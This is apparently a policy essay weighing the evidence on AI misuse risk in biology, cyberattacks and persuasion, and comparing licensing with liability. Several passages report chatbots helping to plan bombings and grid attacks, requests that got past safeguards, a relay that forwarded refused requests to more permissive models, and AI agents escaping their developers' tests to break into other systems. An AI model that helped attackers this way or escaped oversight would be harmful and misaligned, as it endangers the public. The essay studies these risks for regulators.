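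The trend series for biology have a different weakness. Many benchmarks compare models with specialists, and OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists by 2025. Later models can still score higher, but the comparison no longer helps to interpret their scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to collect data on people as well as models, partly to find out when AI stops adding to what novices can do and when it makes them do worse.

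### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI can test hacking much more directly. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. It succeeded in three of its ten runs.

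AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement because, with so few runs, an equally capable version would come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence, since no model had solved it before and the later version did so in three of ten attempts.

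AISI concludes that a developer can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one. A licensing rule that required new tests only when a model got a new name would therefore leave some important changes untested.

The cyber ranges were fairly easy targets because nobody defended the networks and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. So the results show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not how often it would get past a company's security team.

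AISI uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but with a success rate of 80%. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

The difference between the two estimates matters to anyone writing a law, because over two years the horizon grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

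One reason is that the tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The times for human experts are also uncertain, since AISI measured them for little more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.

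### A harder test that lasted one attempt

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

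Biology trials are slow because people need weeks in a laboratory. Cyber tests run quickly, but models have improved so fast that researchers struggle to build tests that remain difficult. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building a cyber range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI warned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But it calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a skilled person guiding the model could improve it.

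Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. For an official deciding on a release, the result is a strong reason to require safeguards on these models, but it doesn't show whether the existing safeguards would hold.

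### A human trial that was out of date within months

AISI also commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people with limited skills carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 157 people to work on three simulated attacks with or without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the AI group had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

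On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most estimated effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so there were too few successes to detect much uplift, as in the Active Site trial.

AI helped novices most at the beginning of the attacks. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. If that is right, one of AI's main effects may be to increase the number of people who attempt attacks, which a trial with assigned tasks can't measure.

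Safeguards also affected RAND's estimates, which reflect both what the models could do and what their safeguards prevented. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more further messages to make progress. The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, so any comparison of the two trials has to account for safeguards as well as subject.

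RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. It used models that were publicly available in April 2026, and RAND's instructions to it contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The human participants had been given eight hours, and even those with AI had almost never solved the harder challenges.

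RAND published the trial on 28 May and the new test on 25 June. An official who read the trial in early June would have concluded that AI gave amateurs little help, even though models already on sale could do the whole job for them.

The new test had no control arm, but it hardly needed one, because the trial had already shown how rarely people succeeded at the harder challenges by themselves. When an agent does all the work, testing the agent alone comes close to measuring uplift for anyone who can install it. A regulator can therefore get useful evidence about a new model's hacking ability in days, provided the test is still hard enough. Testing the agent alone isn't enough in biology as long as somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

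However, these challenges had no defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people or systems that can notice an attack and respond. Such tests would be expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. But they would be more relevant to a release decision, because defenders also have AI.

Nobody has settled whether AI helps beginners or experts more. RAND's results suggest novices may gain more, but a competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training platform, suggests the opposite. Over three days, 120 teams using AI agents competed against 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams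 gained, while less skilled ones did worse.

The teams chose whether to enter with AI, so differences in talent or preparation may explain some of this. RAND assigned people at random but had too few successes to support a firm conclusion. Neither result is a good basis for designing safeguards around one group of attackers.

### Real attacks, and the failures nobody reports

Cybersecurity has real incidents to study. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group, which it said was backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Since then, AI agents have escaped from their developers' tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Jakarta Post also mentions separate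 AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

These cases prove that attackers use AI. To calculate how often such attacks succeed, an official would need

success rate = successful AI-assisted attacks ÷ all attempted AI-assisted attacks

and both numbers are missing. Anthropic could see failed attempts in the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its own service. Usually nobody is in that position. A company whose firewall blocks an attack may not notice, and if it does notice, it has little reason to tell anyone. Attackers don't report their failures.

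A rise in successful attacks is hard to interpret without data on failed attempts. Suppose AI lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, while better defences make each attempt one-fifth as likely to succeed. The number of successful attacks then doubles. An official who sees only the successes might decide that the new defences were useless and stop funding them, even though successful attacks would have risen tenfold without them.

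Many successful attacks go unrecorded too. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In the same period its warning service told 8,500 organisations that an attacker might have got into their systems. The gap between these figures is large enough that many break-ins may have gone unreported. It can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because some of the suspicions were probably false and some of the reports may have come from organisations that had received no warning.

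It is also hard to tell which attacks involved AI. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses at a much greater scale but has not created new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. If he is right, an AI-assisted break-in may look like an ordinary one to the victim. The best evidence of AI's role would then be the attacker's conversations with the model.

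Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and cybersecurity analysts build a shared database connecting misuse of AI with malicious activity on networks. Analysts could use it to match a suspicious conversation with a break-in elsewhere. It would work best for models that run on a developer's own computers, and attackers could avoid it by switching to a model they had downloaded.

Until such data exist, analysts must estimate the missing numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) follows the same steps as Murray and colleagues' risk models. Its baseline for attacks with little or no AI comes from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, so it is at least partly based on real events. No such baseline is available for most biological risks. The estimated effect of AI is still based largely on opinion.

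### Persuasion can be tested on the outcome itself

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people's minds by having it talk with them and then asking for their views. The experiment is safe if the subject is an ordinary political question, and it takes minutes rather than weeks, so researchers can recruit thousands of people. A 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and others tested 19 AI models with almost 77,000 participants and found that conversations containing more checkable factual claims were more persuasive.

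*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and participants were not told whether their partner was human.

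The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved it. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
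| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, the researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none did better than the AI average.

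The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

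A regulator could use an experiment like this to test a safeguard before imposing it. For example, there is already evidence that limiting the length and speed of automated political messages could remove AI's advantage over expert humans in conversation. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of it at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The confidence interval for the difference between the two ran from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so luck is very unlikely to explain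 it.

### From a conversation to an election

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Earlier studies followed people for only a month or two, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable lasting effect.

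The timing of a conversation therefore matters for elections. A chatbot conversation the day before the vote may still have most of its immediate effect when people vote, while one the previous spring may have very little. Many people also talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The participants were also paid for their attention. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each of those 10,000 people moves by 12.9 points, the average opinion among the million moves by only 0.13 points. If 20% have the conversation, the average moves by 2.6 points. The trial gives a good estimate of the effect on a person who takes part, but the total effect depends at least as much on the share of voters who would take part without payment.

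Persuasion trials can measure people's opinions on a policy or how much of a £1 bonus they give away, but these are not the same as votes or major decisions. A researcher could in principle give a persuasive chatbot to voters in some randomly chosen districts and compare the election results. But if the chatbot worked, the experiment would have interfered with a real election. So although persuasion is easier to test than biology, researchers can't freely test its most serious outcome either.

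Persuasion also lacks a good trend series. Hackenburg and colleagues describe early systems that were on average no more persuasive than people, later models that matched online workers, and then models that beat experts. This clearly suggests improvement, but the studies used different topics, audiences and opponents, so their results can't be used to calculate how fast AI is improving. A regulator could create a comparable series fairly cheaply by paying for the same experiment every year, with the same topics and the same control conversation.

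### Why influence campaigns leave so few incidents

Hackenburg and colleagues say that political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. An incident database can record that someone ran such an operation. The harm is much harder to record, because it consists of people believing or doing things they otherwise would not.

Suppose a covert campaign persuades 2,000 people to switch candidates in an election with a million voters. This could reverse a result decided by fewer than 4,000 votes, but a poll with a three-point margin of error would not detect a change by 0.2% of voters. Those voters would be unlikely to complain, since they would think they had made up their own minds. Even if one of them learned that she had been talking to an AI, she couldn't know how she would have voted without it.

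Persuasion is also usually legal. Unlike a hacked computer, which is evidence of a crime, a persuasive message may be part of normal politics. A campaign may be harmful because it lies, or because it uses fake citizens to hide a foreign government's involvement. To establish this, an investigator needs records from the social media company and perhaps the AI developer. The public count of influence campaigns therefore depends heavily on how hard those companies look for them and how much they choose to publish.

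The short list of proven cases doesn't mean that the harm is small. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. They suggest that analysts give no estimate when experts can't agree or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The effect of AI influence campaigns on elections probably meets this test, in which case a regulator should record the harm as unknown rather than low.

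Judging a rule by whether it makes reported campaigns disappear would also be a mistake. One popular proposal would require labels on AI-written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make such messages less persuasive. Voters may still have a right to know who or what is writing to them, but a legislator who expects labels to reduce AI's influence would need better evidence.

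The table summarises what regulators can get from each kind of evidence.

| | Uplift trials | Incident data | Trend series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on written work, but inconclusive results in the laboratory. Trials can't cover the making or release of a real weapon. | No known AI-enabled attack with mass casualties | Models already outscore most specialists, so higher scores are hard to relate to practical ability. |
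| Cyber | People gained little from 2025 chatbots, but 2026 agents completed the same tasks alone. Tests rarely include active defenders. | Real attacks, but no reliable count of failures or of AI's share | Doubling times of eight and then 4.7 months, on tasks that the best models have since mastered |
| Persuasion | Large, precise experiments on opinions and small donations, but not on votes | Some known campaigns, with almost no way to measure their effect | Clear improvement, but no repeated measurement on one scale |

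## Does the absence of a catastrophe show that the risk is low?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, general-purpose AI has billions of users, according to Mengesha and colleagues, yet there is no publicly known mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. Some people see this as evidence that the risk is low. They argue that a few of these users must want to kill many people, and that if AI made mass killing much easier, one of them would probably have done it by now. On this view, a law aimed at such attacks would impose burdens for little benefit.

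*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the US technology think tank ITIF, made an early, related argument, treating the first wave of fear about AI and biological weapons as a warning against premature regulation. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) argues against new rules and lists forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it says were inaccurate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) discusses older predictions that nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation would end civilisation. It observes that so far "civilization has not been destroyed", but accepts that each prediction deserves its own evaluation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the continued absence of the predicted dangers "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

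Most of these writers are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and only some are thinking of criminals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He meant the prediction that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals behind. The failure of such a forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it is poor evidence about what people can do with existing models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is skeptical of machines with motives of their own but still warns that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI.

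Amodei's prediction about biological weapons hasn't clearly failed either. ITIF quotes him telling Congress that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That claim is about who could carry out an attack, so it could be true even in a year without one.

### What four quiet years rule out

The argument about misuse is worth testing directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts. Suppose attacks happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. Then

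chance of no attacks in T years = e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no attacks in T years falls to 5% when λT, the expected number of attacks, is about 3. Statisticians call the resulting shortcut the rule of three. After T years without an attack, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ T attacks a year. For four years, the limit is 0.75 attacks a year.

That is not very reassuring, since a rate of 0.75 a year means three mass-casualty attacks every four years. A legislature would need 300 years without an attack to be equally confident that the rate was below one per century. The table shows how likely four years without an attack would be at different rates.

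| Average rate | Chance of four years without an attack |
|---|---|
| One a year | 2% |
| One every 5 years | 45% |
| One every 100 years | 96% |
| One every 1,000 years | 99.6% |

The record is strong evidence against the view that public access to chatbots would cause such an attack every year. But it barely helps to distinguish between the rates in the last two rows, and those are the rates that matter for a sufficiently deadly attack. If an attack would kill a million people, a rate of one per century means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, and one per thousand years means 1,000.

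The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the models keep improving. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year, from r in the first year to 8r in the fourth, and that no attacks occur in those four years. The expected number of attacks over the period is 15r. The rule's upper limit on this total is 3, so r can be as high as 0.2. The rate in the fifth year is 16r, which could be as high as 3.2 attacks. This is an upper limit and a very unlikely outcome, but an official could not rule it out after four years without an attack.

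### How much should an estimate change?

An upper limit doesn't indicate which rate is most likely. For that, one can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose an official thinks the rate of attacks is either 0.01 or 0.2 a year and considers the two equally likely. The chance of four years without an attack is 96% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one, a ratio of 2.1. After four such years, she should raise her probability for the lower rate from 50% to about 68%. Her estimate of the chance of an attack in the following year then falls from 9.6% to 6.5%.

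The sceptics are right that the absence of an attack is evidence of lower risk, but the evidence is weak, and it gets weaker as the harm gets rarer. If the official had been choosing between rates of 0.001 and 0.01, she would have moved only from 50% each to 51% for the lower rate and 49% for the higher.

The result also depends on what she believed at the start. If she had been 90% sure of the higher rate of 0.2, she would still be 81% sure of it after four quiet years. Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die* gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction". The author calls this figure off-the-cuff and gives no date for it. If the risk were spread evenly over 30 years, it would be about 1.2% a year, and the chance of four quiet years would be 95%. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a much lower figure, 0.2%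 for a very deadly human-caused outbreak in 2028. The record so far is close to what we would expect under either estimate, so it can't settle the disagreement between them.

### The record belongs to older models

For most of the four years, people were using models much weaker than the current ones. If serious help became available only with models like Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards in May 2025, the relevant record is about 18 months long and the rule of three gives an upper limit of two attacks a year. The record for the strongest models is even shorter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, which concerned illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models, but Fable was not released until June 2026.

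The risk might also rise suddenly rather than gradually. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes three abilities that future systems may gain: identifying viruses that could cause an epidemic, coaching people in the laboratory, and planning an attack. Each would weaken a different barrier to carrying one out. If a lack of laboratory skill stops most would-be attackers, one would expect years without an attack until AI can teach that skill, and those years are very weak evidence about what would happen afterwards.

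Software security may be an example of such a change. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities disclosed in late October 2026 became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. He was cautious about how much harm had followed. A large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange was in the news that week, but such thefts had been happening for years, and he thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working. Still, anyone who had taken the calm of earlier years as evidence of low risk would have had to reconsider within days.

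### Did safeguards keep the record clean?

If safeguards prevented attacks, the absence of attacks while they were in place can't justify removing them. If they stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, a rate of up to 0.75 attacks a year with safeguards corresponds to up to 7.5 without them. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its refusals, so an official deciding whether to allow publication would be wrong to treat years in which most people used protected models as evidence that it is safe.

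But safeguards have failed often enough that they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as members of the public asked four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. All four helped. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and judged that a third of the models gave useful help, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026).

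Similar cases have occurred outside tests. Mediafax's Romanian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation says that in early 2026 ChatGPT gave instructions to some users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI later banned these users. It was unclear whether such users were trying to make weapons or only testing what the chatbots would say.

The sceptics are right that if people could get help and no catastrophe followed, practical difficulty or a lack of intent must have prevented much of the harm. But those barriers may not hold against a better model, and a chatbot that helps to plan a bombing may not help equally well with a virus. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both effective safeguards and these other barriers, so a regulator has to test the safeguards, as the federal investigators did, to find out how much they contribute.

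### Attempts that are hidden or unfinished

Nobody could hide a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, but AI's part in it could go unnoticed, as it could in many smaller incidents. Researchers at Cambridge University interviewed militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, about their use of chatbots. According to ICCT, the militants use them to make explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics, and say they "use it a lot". If one of those bombs killed dozens of people, officials would probably record it as an ordinary bombing. The absence of known AI-enabled attacks is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it would be if somebody checked every attack for AI involvement.

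Some attempts may still be under way. An attacker has to find materials, practise and avoid the police, so any attack that a model makes possible would come some time after its release. If preparation takes two years, people who started in 2025 will not be ready until 2027. Only those who began in the first two years of the record would have had time to attack, so the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.75 to 1.5 attacks a year.

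A developer may see such preparations long before the government does. Mediafax reports that OpenAI did not alert the authorities when it banned users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, and that no federal law requires companies to report such users. Officials may therefore have heard of no attempts because no one reported them.

### Few people try to use biological weapons

The strongest reason to think the risk is low is that biological attacks were rare before AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at "less than a couple dozen". The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and hardly any of them have ever attacked anyone. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says most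 people don't want to be terrorists because "they're busy". The deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

People who do want to kill usually have better weapons available. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They consider biological weapons hard to make and poorly suited to attacks. An attacker can't aim a virus, choose when it spreads, or vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. A bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. AI may make biological weapons easier to produce, but it also makes bombings easier to plan, so it may not change which weapon an attacker picks.

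The long record before AI puts a much tighter limit on the risk than the four years since ChatGPT. No terrorist is known to have killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the past century, so by the rule of three, the rate of such attacks was probably below 3% a year. The century also included many wars and several generations of trained biologists, which strengthens the evidence. Its weakness is that nearly all of those years came before AI, and only the short record since ChatGPT covers current conditions.

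One compromise is to start from the historical rate and ask how much AI might multiply it. Suppose the rate before AI was 0.5% a year and AI has raised it fivefold, to 2.5%. There would still be a 90% chance of seeing no attack in four years. So AI could have increased the risk a great deal even if no attack has occurred.

Whether such an increase is plausible depends on why attacks have been rare. Transformer points out that people with the motive have seldom had the skill. Suppose 1,000 people in the world wanted to start an epidemic and only one of them knew how. If AI taught 50 of the others, the number of capable attackers would rise from one to 51 without anyone becoming more violent. Olvera's interviewees might reply that most of the 50 would still choose a bomb, and that not all of them would master the laboratory work. Batalis says that there have been too few attacks to tell whether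 a lack of knowledge prevents them.

Because few people intend to carry out attacks, we should expect few of them, and any estimate of the risk that ignores this will be too high. But it doesn't rule out a large increase from a low starting point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that bioterrorism has been extremely rare but says this is no reason to be "sanguine" about AI. The historical record is more useful to a regulator for deciding how much a safeguard may reasonably cost than for deciding that none is necessary.

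### Would anyone be left to notice?

Some philosophers think that past survival is even weaker evidence when the disaster in question would kill everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start from the fact that people can only look back on a history that they survived. Even on a planet where such disasters were common, anyone alive to study the past would find none in recent history. They conclude that the historical record can make threats such as asteroid impacts look less frequent than they are. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers and has nothing to do with the company.)

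An observer who takes her own existence for granted was certain to find that humanity had survived, whether the risk was high or low. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds. Critics reply that she shouldn't take her existence for granted. They argue that humanity was more likely to survive this long if the risk was low, so her existence is evidence of low risk, like any other record without a catastrophe.

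Regulators can mostly set this dispute aside, because it concerns only disasters that would leave no observers, or far fewer of them. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would be among the worst events in history, but about 99% of humanity would survive to record it, so the absence of such a pandemic since 2022 is ordinary evidence about the risk. The fact that AI has not killed everyone is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, even on the critics' view, because the record is only four years long.

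### What near misses and blocked attempts add

When disasters are too rare to count, officials can study near misses, as nuclear plants and airlines routinely do. In a near miss, some of the barriers to a disaster fail and a later one holds, so it gives evidence about each barrier separately.

Suppose police arrest two people in four years, each of whom has built a working biological weapon. There have been no attacks, so the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.75 attacks a year. But if police normally stop four out of five such plots, two arrests suggest about 2.5 plots in total and an average of one attack every eight years. If they stop 19 out of 20, the average is one every 38 years. Either estimate is far more useful to a legislator than the upper limit from the rule of three.

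The calculation requires knowing how reliable the police are, and two arrests are too few to establish that. By the rule of three, if a barrier has stopped all of n attempts and n is reasonably large, one can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. A barrier that has stopped 30 out of 30 attempts could therefore still let through one in ten. If it has stopped two out of two, an exact calculation shows that it could fail more than three quarters of the time.

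ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI. This weakens the argument that no one who intends violence is turning to AI. But a plotter who consulted a chatbot might have found the same answer with a search engine, so the number of plots doesn't show how much more dangerous AI made them.

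Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group's intent was clear and some of its requests had got past the safeguards, but engineering problems seem to have stopped the attempt. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

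The biological cases in the same report are much harder to interpret. Anthropic described five in detail and found about 35 research efforts that looked potentially concerning in one 30-day period (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The people in the five cases were working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company could not say they intended harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine.

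Experts who read the report disagreed about what it meant. *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson's commentary on the reaction, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no example of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Wain-Hobson finds it telling that the researchers hid their identities and evaded controls. That is suspicious, but scientists in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude would have to disguise their location to use it even for harmless work.

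Any estimate depends heavily on the intent of the people involved, which is uncertain. If 35 new research efforts of this kind appeared every month, there would be 420 a year. If one in 100 of the people behind them wanted to build a weapon, Anthropic alone would see about four serious attempts a year; if one in 10,000 did, it would see one every 24 years. A regulator would learn more from carefully investigating a random sample of these cases than from another year without an attack.

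Blocking a request also does not necessarily prevent the attempt. In one of the five cases, Claude's safety filter stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. According to *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026), the request had come through an intermediary platform that automatically forwarded refused requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access with new identities.

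## What evidence do licensing and liability each need?

Licensing and liability both give companies a reason to be careful, but they need different evidence. Licensing depends on a forecast about a model the public has not yet used, whereas a court deciding liability needs evidence of how a harm happened. When Claude refused to help with the grant application, the attempt had harmed nobody, so a court would have had nothing to compensate. A licensing body could still have treated the case as a reason to demand better safeguards before Anthropic's next release.

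### Shavell's four considerations

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice depends on four considerations. Two generally favour liability, because companies usually know more about the risk than regulators do and lawsuits usually cost less to run than regulation. The other two generally favour regulation, because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes or may escape a lawsuit.

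Knowledge matters because liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which works well if they understand the risk best. AI developers have most of the expertise. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of AI computing power is privately owned and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. But developers don't always know what their own models are doing, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed, and governments may know more than developers about weapons and the people trying to build them. So developers' knowledge is a weaker reason to prefer liability for frontier AI than Shavell's general argument suggests.

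Developers' limited ability to pay damages favours regulation over liability. A large developer could compensate the victims of an ordinary hack, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic. A small company that modifies a downloaded model might be unable to cover the damage from even a moderately serious cyberattack.

Companies can also escape lawsuits over AI more easily than lawsuits over many other products, because victims may not know that AI was involved or which model an attacker used. Shavell thought regulation had an advantage when harms were spread across many people or hard to trace, and many AI harms are both.

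Liability is usually cheaper to administer than licensing, because courts act only when somebody sues, while a licensing body also has to examine harmless products. The difference matters less when a rule covers only a few developers. Thirty trials as expensive as Active Site's would cost $57 million, which is small compared with a harm of $10 billion, though finding people to run them would be harder than paying for them.

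Shavell concluded that governments should often use regulation and liability together. He also thought companies that follow the rules should still be open to lawsuits, because otherwise they would have no reason to do more than the rules require.

### Why a company may face only 5% of the cost

One can combine the second and third considerations in a formula:

expected payment = chance that victims win × the smaller of the harm and what the company can pay

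Suppose an AI model causes $10 billion of harm, its developer is worth $1 billion, and the victims have an even chance of proving their case. The expected payment is 0.5 × $1 billion = $500 million, or 5% of the harm. The table shows how this changes if the victims have better evidence or the developer has more money or insurance.

| What the company can pay | Chance that victims win | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
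|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| $1 billion | 90% | $0.9 billion | 9% |
| $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion | 50% |
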